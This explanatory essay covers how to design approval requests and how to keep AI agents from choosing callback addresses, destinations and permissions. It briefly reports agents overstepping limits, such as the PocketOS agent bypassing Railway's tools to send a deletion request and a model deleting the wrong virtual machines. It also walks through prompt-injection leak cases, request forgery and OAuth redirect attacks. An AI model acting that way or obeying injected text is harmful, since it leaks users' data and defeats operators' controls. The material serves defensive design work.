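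People engage with plans, as Claude Code users' frequent rejections suggest, but they review them before the agent has discovered what it will have to decide. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six attempts, it couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. Nobody reviewing the plan could have objected to that estimate.

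Magentic-UI lets users edit the plan before it runs and still asks for their approval before an irreversible action. A plan can also set limits that the harness enforces. For example, a manager might approve deleting up to 250 files from one named folder and sending one email to one named address. The agent would then have to make a new request for anything beyond that.

Payment law treats batches in a similar way. A customer can approve many payments at once, but the authentication must be specific to the total amount and the payees. According to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority (EBA), a batch might contain thousands of account numbers. Tying the approval to all of them stops anyone from swapping one later, but it doesn't help the customer spot an account number that was wrong from the start.

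Standing rules save the most time but let the most actions go unreviewed. Cloudscape Design System offers three durations for approving routine requests: this time, this chat, and always. The two longer ones also cover later calls to the same tool, whatever the arguments. If the manager chose "this chat" when the agent wanted to delete a temporary folder, the agent could also delete the customer exports later in that chat without asking. Cloudscape omits the choice of duration when the request concerns a single consequential action.

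Better rules exist mainly in research. Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. Some proposals let users write detailed rules that ordinary software can enforce without a model's judgement. The commercial agents tended either to ask for approval very often or to hand the decision to an automated reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. But they let users change permissions later, which few of the research systems allowed.

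However, users rarely have a reason to make such changes. Wang and colleagues point out that each "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and that nothing in current products systematically narrows it again. An expiry date on every standing rule would be a simple remedy.

The nightly deletion needs a standing rule because the manager will be asleep when it runs. The rule could allow the agent to delete files from the exports folder if they are more than 90 days old and backed up. It could also limit deletions to 20 files a night and expire after three months. If 400 files were eligible one night, the job would stop until someone had looked into it.

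### Typed confirmation and second approvers

For irreversible actions, Cloudscape Design System also recommends requiring the user to type a confirmation phrase before the approval button becomes active. It gives no figures on how many mistakes this prevents, and the browser studies suggest that an extra step achieves little by itself.

Asking the user to type a confirmation can help if they have to supply the detail most likely to be wrong. A user who has to type the name of the machine they want to remove, without copying it from the request, may notice that the agent has picked a different one. Typing a fixed word such as "DELETE" can become automatic. Typing the name is worth the extra effort for rare, irreversible actions with one obvious target, but it would also become automatic if users did it every day.

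Adding a second approver takes more time, since two people have to read the request and the work waits for both. If each reviewer independently catches 13.6% of unwanted deletions, together they would catch about 25%. If the second approval costs $10 in time and delay, and the other values in the deletion example stay the same, it is worthwhile only when a mistake could cost roughly $18,000 or more.

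That estimate is generous, because two people looking at the same incomplete request will tend to miss the same mistake. A second approver helps most when they know something the first doesn't. For the customer exports, that might be the person in sales who uses them. A second approver also makes sense when the loss would fall on people the first approver can't speak for, or when the first approver might gain from the action.

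### Two requests for the same deletion

A poor request for tonight's deletion might look like this:

```text
Allow delete_files?

I need to tidy up some old files to finish your task.

[Allow]   [Always allow]   [Cancel]
```

The explanation comes from the model, and it doesn't mention customers, a folder or a number. The manager can't tell whether the files are recoverable. "Always allow" would also cover every other folder the tool can reach.

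A better request, written by the harness, might be:

```text
Permanently delete 214 customer export files?

You asked:     "delete the customer export files older than 90 days"
Folder:        customer-exports (archive subfolder not included)
Age based on:  date created
Files:         created 4 January to 2 September 2026   [View all 214]
Recent use:    12 files opened in the past 30 days     [View these 12]
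Backup:        none found; you can't undo this deletion

Your approval covers these 214 files, once, until 17:00 today.

[Don't delete]   [Change selection]   [Delete 214 files]
```

The first line contains the essentials for a manager who reads nothing else. The next few lines settle whether the archive counts and how to measure a file's age, which the manager's instruction left open. The line about recent use identifies the 12 files most likely to have been included by mistake, so the manager can check those closely instead of skimming all 214.

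The request offers "Change selection" so that a person who objects to a few files doesn't have to choose between deleting everything and stopping the job. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study asked for an option besides accepting or rejecting what the agent proposed.

The line about the backup may make the manager reconsider the whole task. After reading it, a sensible manager would choose "Don't delete", ask the IT department for a backup and run the job the next day. The email to the accountant needs its own request, showing the full address and the text of the summary, because nothing on this screen would help the manager judge them.

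## Why the agent should not choose destinations or permissions

A good approval request lets an office manager check which files the agent will delete. It is much less useful for checking the address where a nightly job will send its notices, because the manager can't tell from an unfamiliar address who will read them.

The argument for keeping this choice away from the agent has four premises:

1. Text that the agent reads, or a mistake of its own, can alter any value it writes.
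2. A destination or permission governs everything the job does later, so one wrong value does harm repeatedly.
3. The user usually can't see that harm.
4. The right value seldom depends on anything the agent learns during the task.

If all four are true, letting the agent choose adds risk without any benefit. Someone else, usually the operator, should fix the value before the agent starts work.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

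The idea is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler (a program that translates source code into executable form) and name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to any file in the compiler's own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

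Hardy blames the compiler's two sources of authority. It could write to the customer's files because the customer was running it, and to its own directory because Tymshare had given it permission. When it opened a file, it had no way to specify which authority to use, so it used Tymshare's permission to open the file the customer had named. A confused deputy is a program that mistakenly uses its legitimate authority for a party who lacks that authority.

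Similarly, the agent that schedules the nightly job can read the customer exports because the company gave it access. If a stranger's comment in one of them leads the agent to send notices to an address the stranger chose, the agent does so with the company's authority.

Tymshare could have programmed the compiler to reject the billing file's name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and some people had good reasons to write there. The rules for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Each change to the rules either made a secure program insecure by adding a permission or broke a legitimate program by adding a restriction.

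Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give permission to use it. With them, Tymshare would have given the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each customer would have supplied one for the output file. A customer without access to the billing file could not have supplied a capability for it.

Capabilities protect an agent less reliably than they would have protected the compiler. The compiler was ordinary code and would always have used each capability for its intended purpose. A language model with one capability for emailing the accountant and another for emailing clients may still use the wrong one if it reads a document containing instructions to do so. The harness should therefore give the agent only the capabilities its task requires.

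### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", lists three conditions an attacker needs to steal data through an agent. The agent must have access to private data, read untrusted content, and be able to communicate with the outside world.

The nightly job meets all three conditions. The exports contain customer details, strangers wrote the comments in them, and the callback sends messages out. The company can't keep the agent away from the exports without giving up the task, but it can easily set the callback's destination in advance. A hostile comment might still cause the agent to put customer details in the notice, but the notice would go to the company's own server, where the attacker can't read it.

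Willison (2026) collected dozens of reported cases of such leaks in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* and found that vendors usually fixed them by closing the route by which data could leave. In a June 2026 post about ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, he calls that route the easiest of the three conditions to remove without making the system far less useful. Lockdown Mode limits outgoing requests but doesn't stop hostile text from distorting an answer.

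Fixing the destination works only if the attacker can't read what arrives there. In January 2026, Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, could by default send web requests only to a list of approved domains. According to Willison, the security company Prompt Armor found that the list included Anthropic's own service, where an attacker could also have an account and collect files the agent sent to it. The operator therefore has to fix the account as well as the domain.

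### Newer models resist most injections

Hostile text alters what an agent writes less often than it used to. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), most known attacks meant to make ChatGPT pass on secrets fail because the model refuses. A reader could reasonably ask why such a model shouldn't choose an address.

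One reason is that some attacks still work. OpenAI describes a 2025 email, written to look like ordinary office correspondence, that succeeded in 50% of tests. It concludes that designers should limit the damage a deceived agent can do, much as a company limits the refunds a customer service employee can give. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result and considers even blocking 99% of attacks inadequate, because attackers will look for the 1% that work. They can also try repeatedly with little effort. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who submits 1,000 comments has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

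Agents also make mistakes without an attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the rule of thumb that anything an agent can do for its user can also happen through a model's mistake or an injection. GPT-5.6 Sol deleted the wrong virtual machines when nobody was attacking it. A model that resisted every injection could still send a company's logs to the wrong account.

Better models make a wrong value less likely, but not impossible. Whether the agent should be given a choice anyway depends on how much is lost by taking it away. Setting a callback URL takes the IT department a few minutes, so even a small risk is worth removing. An agent that browses the web would be much less useful with a fixed list of addresses, so a model's resistance to prompt injection is a good reason to allow it more freedom.

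### How long the harm lasts and who notices it

An agent that emails a summary to the wrong person leaks it once, but if it registers the wrong callback URL, a notice goes there every night, or about 90 times in three months. An excessive permission also lasts, so an attacker could later use prompt injection to exploit access that the original task never needed.

Some destinations and permissions are temporary, such as a callback for a single job or a token that expires in an hour. Giving every destination and permission an expiry date would limit repeated harm, but a single delivery can still cause harm if it contains the whole customer list.

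People are also more likely to notice some wrong values than others. If the finishing notice goes to the wrong address, the manager doesn't receive it and may wonder why. Nobody in the office expects to receive telemetry, so nobody will miss it. An excessive permission may cause no visible problem until someone uses it. The IT department could review a list of every destination and permission in use each month, but this would catch wrong values only after the first data had gone out.

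### When the task supplies the address

The agent doesn't need to work out the right values for the nightly job. The company already had a notification address, a monitoring service and a folder of exports before the manager typed the request, and nothing in a customer's file could make a different callback address correct.

Other tasks depend on what the agent finds. A research agent can't list in advance every website it will need, and a user may ask an agent to write to someone new. Wang and colleagues argue that users can't specify every permission beforehand, because new goals emerge during the work and the agent has to change its plan.

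*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how common this is. It classifies the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent work, by whether the right steps depend on what the agent reads. They do in 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but in about 43% of tasks in the chat program Slack and 44% of banking tasks. This shows that planning everything in advance suits some kinds of work much better than others. The figures don't measure destinations directly, since an agent may have to change its steps while the address stays the same.

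An agent can browse widely without writing its own addresses. Willison explains that Claude's web fetching tool opens only exact addresses that the user entered or that its search tool returned, so hostile text can't make it build an address containing private data. The tool originally also followed links on pages it had fetched. In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a weakness in this exception that let a hostile site learn a user's name, home city and employer from which of its links the agent followed. Anthropic removed the exception, so the tool can no longer follow links from one page to another, which makes it less useful for research.

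New recipients are easier to handle if the user types the address, because the harness can copy it from the user's message. If the user says the address is in a document, the agent has to rely on text that someone else may have written.

The objection therefore holds for open-ended browsing and for recipients the agent has to look up, but it is weak for callbacks and telemetry. The agent may well discover that it needs another permission, but it can request one and leave the decision to a person or a policy.

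### Why asking the user is a weak substitute

A designer could let the agent propose any address and ask the user to confirm it. This would keep the tool flexible, and the user has the authority to decide.

Suppose the agent has a 0.5% chance of choosing a wrong callback address, and a wrong address would cost the company $20,000. Without any check, the average loss is $100. If the manager catches 13.6% of wrong addresses, the average loss falls to $86.40, and interruptions and mistaken refusals add about $1.50. If the IT department sets the address itself, it might spend $50 of staff time once and cover every job the company schedules. The 13.6% comes from a test with dangerous commands, and people may do worse with unfamiliar addresses.

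The IT department can also make a mistake, which would affect every job. But it sets the address once, has time to test it, and isn't working from a document that a stranger wrote. A harder problem is that the company's interests may differ from its users'. A fixed destination protects users from the agent's choice but not from the company's, so they still need to be told where their data goes.

Asking the user works better when they know the answer or can check it. The manager can recognise the accountant's email address, or phone the accountant to check a new one. Confirmation is therefore a reasonable safeguard for new recipients but a poor one for callback URLs and monitoring services.

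### Three designs for the scheduled job

In the original version of the tool, the agent writes the callback address:

```json
{
  "name": "create_schedule",
  "arguments": {
    "task": "clean-exports",
    "time": "02:00",
    "callback_url": "(any address the agent writes)"
  }
}
```

*Leave the address out.* The strictest design removes the argument from the tool:

```json
{
  "name": "create_schedule",
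  "arguments": {
    "task": "clean-exports",
    "time": "02:00"
  }
}
```

The harness adds the address from the IT department's settings when it creates the job. Hostile text can't change the address through this tool, because the tool no longer accepts one. The company can handle the agent's other two additions the same way, by removing `set_logging` and `request_access` and giving the job a monitoring service and a limited token in advance. This design is rigid, however, because someone in IT has to change the settings if the sales team also wants the notices.

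*Choose from a list.* The agent picks a registered name, and the harness looks up the address:

```json
{
  "name": "create_schedule",
  "arguments": {
    "task": "clean-exports",
    "time": "02:00",
    "notify": "office-manager"
  }
}
```

The tool might accept only `office-manager` and `it-helpdesk`. The agent can still choose the wrong one, but the notice stays inside the company.

Someone has to maintain the list of allowed destinations, and the agent must not be able to add to it. In September 2025, Willison described a leak in a Salesforce agent product whose list of trusted domains still included an expired domain. Security researchers registered that domain and received data from the agent.

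*Ask a person to approve the full address.* The agent can write any address, but the harness holds the call and shows the user a request such as this:

```text
Send this job's notices to a new address?

Address:      (the full address, with its owner if known)
Chosen by:    the agent; it does not appear in your request
Contents:     names of deleted files, some with customer names
How often:    every night until 1 March 2027

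[Don't send]   [Use the office address]   [Allow this address]
```

ChatGPT has a similar safeguard called Safe Url. According to OpenAI, it is designed to detect when the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way.

A company can combine these designs. The nightly job doesn't need to choose a callback address, so the company can leave that argument out. A support agent that has to alert different teams could choose from a list, and an agent that writes to new clients could ask for approval.

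None of these designs works if the agent can bypass the tool. The PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's tools and sent its deletion request directly. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers warn that a single injected instruction could make an agent with unrestricted command-line access leak data. The company also has to restrict which addresses the agent's commands can reach.

### Judging a value by where it came from

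The email to the accountant fits none of these designs perfectly. The recipient may change, so the company can't always set the address in advance, but an address from the company's address book is much safer than one from a customer's comment. Two research systems from 2025 decide whether to allow a value based on where it came from.

The first is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues built at Google DeepMind to fix a weakness in an earlier design by Willison. In his design, one language model planned the work and called the tools but never received untrusted text, while a second read that text but had no tools. Willison (2025) explains the weakness in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. If a user says the recipient's address is in some meeting notes, the second model has to find it there, and hostile text in the notes can make it return a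 different address.

Suppose the manager asks the agent to email the accountant at the address on the latest invoice. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

1. The planning model sees only the manager's request and writes a short program that opens the invoice, finds the address and sends the email.
2. The second model reads the invoice and returns an address.
3. The software that runs the program records that the address came from the invoice.
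4. Before sending the email, the software checks the recipient. It can send to a known, trusted address immediately and ask the manager about an unknown one.

Hostile text in the invoice might change the address, but it can't add steps to the program or conceal where the address came from. But somebody has to write and maintain the rules about what to trust. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden and the risk that users will tire of the system's questions.

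The second system is FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft. It labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and can also record who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was. Only people who could read both pieces may read the result:

readers(A and B together) = readers(A) ∩ readers(B)

In an example from Microsoft, an agent answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex some sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about sales. A reply based on both emails can go only to people allowed to read both, {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own. This check catches a mistake that a rule about addresses would miss, because Marco's address is correct and nobody has attacked the agent.

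FIDES can also apply different rules to different parts of a call. For a message, it can require the recipient to come from a trusted source while letting the body draw on a web search. The planning model normally works with a placeholder instead of the untrusted text. If the plan depends on something in that text, a separate model can answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, which gives an attacker very little influence over the plan.

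These systems are much better at controlling where information goes than whether it is true. A hostile email could still make the second model write an empty or misleading summary, which the agent would then send to the right person.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against FIDES with its checks switched on. When nobody was attacking, the agents completed these shares of their tasks:

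| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of these failures are intentional. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. Others happened because GPT-4o handled the placeholders badly. Even with the checks off, FIDES's task completion rate was 23.7 percentage points lower than the ordinary agent's. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the difference was 6.3 points, so the drop with current models would probably be smaller than the table shows.

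Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, built their own version of CaMeL and tested it with five models. It completed 11% to 31% of tasks, compared with 21% to 61% for unprotected agents. They were promoting a competing system, PACT, and their versions of the older systems may be imperfect. For example, their FIDES let some attacks through, while the original stopped them all. They also describe FIDES as judging each tool call as a whole, but Costa and colleagues treat recipients and messages separately.

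PACT gives each argument a role. Outside text can supply the body of a message, but not a recipient, web address or file path. PACT stopped every attack on the three strongest models. These models completed 38% to 46% of tasks with PACT, 29% to 31% with the rebuilt CaMeL and 46% to 60% without protection. Only one to three of the 27 attacks had succeeded against each model without protection, so the gain in security was small in absolute terms.

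PACT's main difficulty is labelling. On 20 real tools, it assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and correctly identified a value's origin 77.4% of the time. Tracking origins across several steps matters because an attacker's address may pass through a summary or a file before it reaches the email tool. In a controlled test, Fan and colleagues found that security fell from 100% to 80% without this tracking.

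*SPA* (2026) reports an even starker trade-off for an agent that plans its work before reading untrusted data. Adding checks on where values came from reduced completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0% and successful attacks from four in 949 to none. Few offices would give up almost half of an agent's useful work for that protection, although a bank might, and all four successful attacks were in banking tasks. A determined attacker might also succeed more often than the benchmark's prepared attacks did.

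Fixing a callback URL in advance has almost none of these drawbacks. The benchmark agents failed largely because the checks stopped them from using information that their tasks required, but the nightly job doesn't need to get its callback address from a customer's file. It makes sense to fix such settings and track origins only for values that vary, such as recipients and payees.

Products have been slow to adopt this kind of tracking. Wang and colleagues found that none of the 21 they examined in April 2026 let users label data as trusted or untrusted, and they think the concept doesn't match how users see their data. Microsoft describes an experimental version for GitHub Copilot's command-line agent that assigns the labels automatically, treating text from public code repositories as untrusted and text from private ones as trusted. It asks the user only when an action would break the rules.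 The office manager's company could do the same with email addresses, trusting those in its own address book and asking the manager about any the agent found in a customer's file.

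## Callback URLs

The office manager's nightly job needs a callback URL for its finishing notice, and the same agent may need two other callbacks. If it hands part of a task to another company's agent, that agent has to report back somewhere. If it needs access to an online accounting service, the service has to send a login code somewhere once the manager has agreed. The harm from a wrong address depends on what arrives there:

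| Callback | What arrives | What a wrong address gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing notice | The outcome of the job, perhaps with file names | The contents of the notice, every night |
| Push notification from another agent | The task's status, sometimes the finished work, often a credential | The work, and possibly the means to forge later notices |
| Login redirect | A short-lived code | Access to the user's account |

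### From a status line to a login code

A completion notice that contains only "214 files deleted" is of little use to a stranger. A list of the deleted files reveals more, because the file names may identify the company's customers.

Push notifications can contain much more. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that agents from different organisations use to give each other tasks. The client is the agent that requests the work, and the server is the agent that does it. The A2A specification describes push notifications as requests that the server sends to a "client-provided webhook URL". A webhook is another word for this kind of callback. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, explains that once a client has registered an address, everything it would have received over an open connection goes there instead. If the manager's agent asks an agent at the accountant's firm to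 draft a quarterly report, the draft may arrive at that address.

The accountant's agent also has to prove that a notice comes from it. If it includes a secret token as proof, whoever receives the notice also gets the token and could use it to send forged notices to the right address. Ghumare recommends a separate token for each registration, which limits the damage to one task. A digital signature avoids the problem because the sender can sign a notice with a secret key without revealing the key.

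A 2025 version of A2A's documentation allows a much shorter notice containing only the task's ID and new status. The client then logs in to the server to fetch the rest. A stranger who receives this notice learns that a task has finished, but can't read the report unless the server accepts the ID alone as proof of access. The company could shorten its nightly notice in the same way and keep the list of files on its own system.

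The login redirect is the most sensitive of these addresses. OAuth is the usual standard for giving a program access to an account on another service without sharing the password. A typical login has four steps:

1. The agent's software sends the manager's browser to the accounting service. The request includes a redirect address.
2. The manager logs in and agrees to the access.
3. The service sends the browser to the redirect address with a short-lived code.
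4. The agent's software exchanges the code for an access token.

If the redirect address is wrong, a stranger receives the code at step 3. They may then be able to exchange it for a token and use the manager's account. This is harder if the service requires the agent's software to present its own secret at step 4. Even then, the stranger can try to insert the stolen code into their own session with the legitimate software, as Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues explain in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700).

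### How a callback can open a private network

Suppose the company's scheduler runs on the same office network as a web page that controls the heating. The page has no password because nobody outside the building can reach it. An outsider who can set the job's callback URL enters the page's internal address. The scheduler then sends its notice there, and the heating system accepts the request because it comes from inside the network.

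This is server-side request forgery, which means making a server send a request to an address that the requester could not or should not reach. Unlike a stranger who wants the data in a misdirected notice, the outsider here wants to use the server's position inside the network and may have no use for the notice itself.

The worst result in this example is a cold office, but the scheduler might also be able to reach a database, or the internal service that gives programs in a cloud data centre their credentials. The outsider doesn't always need to see a reply, since the request alone may change something. Error messages can also reveal which internal systems exist. A2A's documentation also mentions that a client could direct notices at an unrelated organisation to overload its servers.

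Agent software still has flaws of this kind. OSV's *CVE-2026-25580* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes one in the download function of Pydantic AI, a framework for building agents. The flaw, rated 8.6 out of 10 for severity, affected applications that accepted message histories from untrusted sources. GitLab's *Advisories for Maven/Org.springaicommunity/Mcp-Client-Security package* (2026) reports that a security library for the Model Context Protocol fetched login-related addresses without checking whether they pointed to the internal network. This flaw affected only installations that let clients register automatically.

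### Five defences and what gets past them

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance covers request forgery during login, when a client fetches addresses that a tool server supplies. It requires developers of clients that run on a server to consider the risk, and recommends but does not require five defences. These defences work in much the same way for callbacks.

The simplest safeguard for a callback URL is to accept only encrypted addresses, which begin with `https`. This keeps others on the network from reading the notice in transit and rules out internal pages that don't support encryption. However, anyone can set up an encrypted website, so the notice may still go to the wrong person.

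Software can also refuse the ranges of IP addresses that internet standards reserve for private networks, which would have protected the heating page. The guidance warns developers not to write this check themselves, because the same address can be written in several number formats and homemade checks often miss some of them. The check also doesn't protect an internal system that has a public address.

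Redirects can defeat a check on the original address, because a public website can send the caller on to an internal address. The guidance recommends applying the same tests to each new address or turning off automatic redirects. Neither measure controls what a recipient does with a notice after receiving it, such as forwarding it to someone else.

As a fourth defence, the guidance suggests connecting to the same IP address that was checked. A callback URL usually contains a domain name, which software has to look up to find the address. If it looks up the name again after the check, someone who controls the name can make it lead to a harmless public address the first time and an internal one the second. FastMCP, a library for building Model Context Protocol servers, has a fetch function that reuses the checked address.

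For a nightly callback, the scheduler should look up the domain name every night, check the resulting IP address and connect to exactly that address. If it kept using the address it found on the first night, notices would fail as soon as the IT department moved its server. These steps don't establish who owns the domain, which may have expired and been registered by someone else since the job began.

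The last defence is an outbound proxy, a separate program that all outgoing requests have to pass through. If the proxy refuses internal destinations, it protects the network even when a developer has forgotten a check. Requests can bypass the proxy unless the operator blocks every other route out. A proxy that refuses only internal destinations still allows requests to any public website. An operator can restrict it to a list of permitted sites, but someone has to decide which sites to include.

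### Why a login redirect must match exactly

An attacker can steal a login code by sending the manager a link that starts a login for the agent's real software but contains a different redirect address. The accounting service therefore has to compare the address in each request with the one the software's developer registered.

Some services let developers register a pattern instead, such as any address under the company's domain. One registration then covers several addresses, but Lodderstedt and colleagues report that attackers have exploited such patterns. A badly written check may accept an address on a stranger's domain because the company's name appears later in the address. Even a correct check can fail if a stranger can take over a part of the domain that the company has abandoned.

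The company's own website can also make a pattern unsafe. Some sites have a page that forwards the browser to any address given in the request. If the pattern covers that page, an attacker can have the service send the browser there, and the page then forwards the browser to the attacker's address.

RFC 9700 therefore requires services to compare the two addresses as exact strings, with an exception for programs on the user's own machine. It also prohibits pages that forward browsers to arbitrary addresses. The Model Context Protocol's guidance applies the same matching rule to proxy servers, which connect agents to an outside service. These servers must not use wildcards, and they must reject a changed address until the client registers again.

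*Authorize your agent with Link Agent Wallet*, from the payments company Stripe, explains how a developer connects a hosted agent that spends money to customers' payment accounts. The developer applies to Stripe, lists every redirect address the agent will use, and receives an ID and a secret. When a customer approves the connection, the redirect address must exactly match one on that list. The code sent to that address works once, and the developer's server has 10 minutes to exchange it.

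Stripe also tells developers to keep the secret out of prompts and the skill files that give an agent its instructions. Only the back end, the developer's own server software, should be able to read it. The model then has no reason to write the redirect address or see the secret. Developers have to register each additional address, including one for a test version, but that is a minor inconvenience compared with the risk of exposing a customer's wallet.

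A service can also establish that an address is legitimate without registration. *FAPI2*, a discussion of login rules for sensitive services such as banking, quotes RFC 9126, a standard that lets a service accept a new redirect address with each request if the client has credentials to identify itself. Lodderstedt and colleagues similarly allow a service to skip further checks when it can verify who sent the request and that nobody has altered it.

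This exception is reasonable for ordinary software, but riskier for an agent, because the credentials show which software sent the request and not whether a hostile document influenced the redirect address in it. If such a document led the model to write an attacker's address, the service would accept it as a genuine request from a trusted client. A company that uses this exception should make sure that ordinary code, rather than the model, writes the redirect address.

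### When a new client uses an old consent

Exact matching stops an attacker from changing an existing client's redirect address, but not from registering a new client with their own address. With some proxy servers, registering a new client is enough to steal access.

Suppose several agents in the company reach the accounting service through one proxy. The proxy uses a single fixed ID, so the accounting service can't tell the agents apart. When the manager first approves access, the service stores a cookie in the browser so that it can skip the consent prompt next time.

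A stranger then registers a new client with the proxy and gets the manager to open a login link for it. The accounting service recognises the cookie and skips its consent page. The proxy treats this as approval and sends a login code to the new client's redirect address. That address belongs to the stranger, who registered it, so it matches the registration. With the code, the stranger can use the proxy to reach the manager's accounts. The proxy is a confused deputy because it has used the manager's consent to one client to give another client access.

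The Model Context Protocol's guidance requires proxies to record which clients each user has approved, and to check that record before sending the user to the outside service. A record of consent that doesn't identify the client isn't enough. If the user hasn't approved the client, the proxy must show its own consent page with the client's name, requested permissions and callback URL.

The redirect address matters because it is where the authorization code will be sent, and a client that registers itself can choose a familiar name. The manager may still find an unfamiliar address hard to judge. But in this attack, the page would appear when the manager wasn't trying to connect anything, which is a good reason to refuse.

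The proxy also has to prevent an attacker from skipping the consent page, which it does with a random value that links the start of a login to its end. The guidance requires the proxy to store the value only after the user has approved, accept it only once, and let it expire quickly, for example after 10 minutes. The proxy rejects any login that returns without a matching value.

The protocol's July 28, 2026 version deprecates automatic client registration, but the attack still works on proxies that support it. Alternatively, the client's developer can publish a file on the web, called a Client ID Metadata Document, that lists the client's name and redirect addresses. A login service can then decide which domains to trust. However, it has to fetch the file from an address that an unknown client supplies, so it needs protection against request forgery.

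### Logins on the user's own machine

Many agents run on the user's computer and have no website to receive a login code, so they have it sent to `localhost`, an address that always means the machine itself. Redirects to this kind of address never leave the computer, and RFC 9700 allows them to be unencrypted. The RFC also requires services to accept any port number (the part of an address that identifies one program's connection) in these redirects, because a program may not know in advance which port will be free.

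Another program on the same computer can receive codes at `localhost`. It can start a login under a well-known agent's identity and point to that agent's published file, which lists `localhost` as a redirect address. Model Context Protocol's *Security considerations* says these files can't prevent such impersonation by themselves.

RFC 9700 requires PKCE for programs without a secret of their own. The program creates a one-time secret when it starts the login and must present it to exchange the authorization code. Another program that intercepts the code can't use it without that secret. PKCE doesn't stop an impostor that starts the login itself, because the impostor then creates the secret.

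The Model Context Protocol's current rules require login services to display the name of the machine that will receive the code. They also recommend an extra warning when a client's redirect addresses are all on `localhost`, and allow services to require attestation, which is further proof of the client's identity. The displayed name helps little because it is `localhost` for both the real agent and an impostor. The warning also appears at every legitimate login, so users may learn to click through it, as many did with browser certificate warnings.

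Attestation could distinguish the two programs, but it is optional and a login service has to support it, so this case has no general solution for now. An attacker first needs a program running on the user's computer, and such a program can already do a lot of damage. Still, a stolen token might open cloud accounts that the program couldn't otherwise reach, and might keep working after someone removes the program. A company can avoid the problem by running the agent on its own server with a registered web address, though the agent then can't work directly with files on the user's machine.

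### What Agent2Agent recommends and its libraries enforce

With A2A push notifications, one organisation supplies the address and another sends requests to it. If the manager's agent registers a bad address with the accountant's firm, the firm risks request forgery in its network, and the manager's company risks losing its report. A check that protects the firm's network doesn't necessarily protect the report.

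A2A's documentation deals mainly with the risk to the server that sends the notices. It tells servers that they "SHOULD NOT blindly trust" a URL from a client. Servers can keep a list of trusted domains where feasible, restrict outgoing traffic, and test whether the recipient wants the notices by sending a unique value to the address and waiting for the recipient to return it.

The test helps against a client that sends notices to a bystander, because the bystander's server won't return the right value. It doesn't show that the address belongs to the client's organisation, since a stranger who wants the accountant's report will return the right value too.

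These are recommendations, and the project's own libraries have left much of the work to the developers who use them. A2A's *Security Guide* for its .NET library says that the library stores callback URLs but doesn't check whether they point to internal addresses or compare them with a list of trusted domains. The guide makes the application's developer responsible for both checks. For the Python library, ishymko proposed shared code in *Prepare URL validation infrastructure for agent card and webhook SSRF protection* that would check a URL's IP address and then connect to that same IP address. The task was still open and unassigned in June 2026.

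Ghumare's example Python server, published that September, includes a place to store callback addresses and a component that sends the notices, but it doesn't check where the notices go. A developer who copied it would have to add that check.

Some third-party libraries do more. The Rust library *adk-server 0.9.0* rejects private addresses and `localhost`. Another Rust library, *a2a-protocol-server 0.5.0*, turns its protection on by default and lets developers allow private addresses for testing. An operator therefore can't assume that software has these checks just because it supports A2A.

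The recipient also needs protection, since a callback address has to accept outside requests. Anyone who discovers the address could send a false notice that a task has finished. A2A's documentation requires the recipient to verify where each notice comes from. It also recommends rejecting old notices, so an attacker can't record a genuine one and resend it later.

### A stranger's address that passes every test

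Suppose a comment in one of the customer exports persuades the manager's agent to send its nightly notice to an ordinary public website that a stranger owns. The company's own notification server, where the notice should go, has an address in the office network. The network checks would treat the two like this:

| Check | Stranger's website | Company's notification server |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | Passes | Passes, if the company has set up encryption |
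| No private address | Passes | Fails |
| No redirect to an internal address | Passes | Passes |
| Same number when checked and used | Passes | Passes |
| Proxy that refuses internal destinations | Passes | Fails |
| Recipient returns the test value | Passes | Passes, if it supports the test |

The checks are there to keep requests out of the internal network, so even when working as intended they would approve the wrong address and reject the right one. Apache's *JMAP Push* notes that JMAP, a standard for email software, requires mail servers to ensure that the address for push notifications is "externally resolvable". It also records that Apache's own server lacked this protection and later gained it. A stranger's website would meet the requirement without any trickery.

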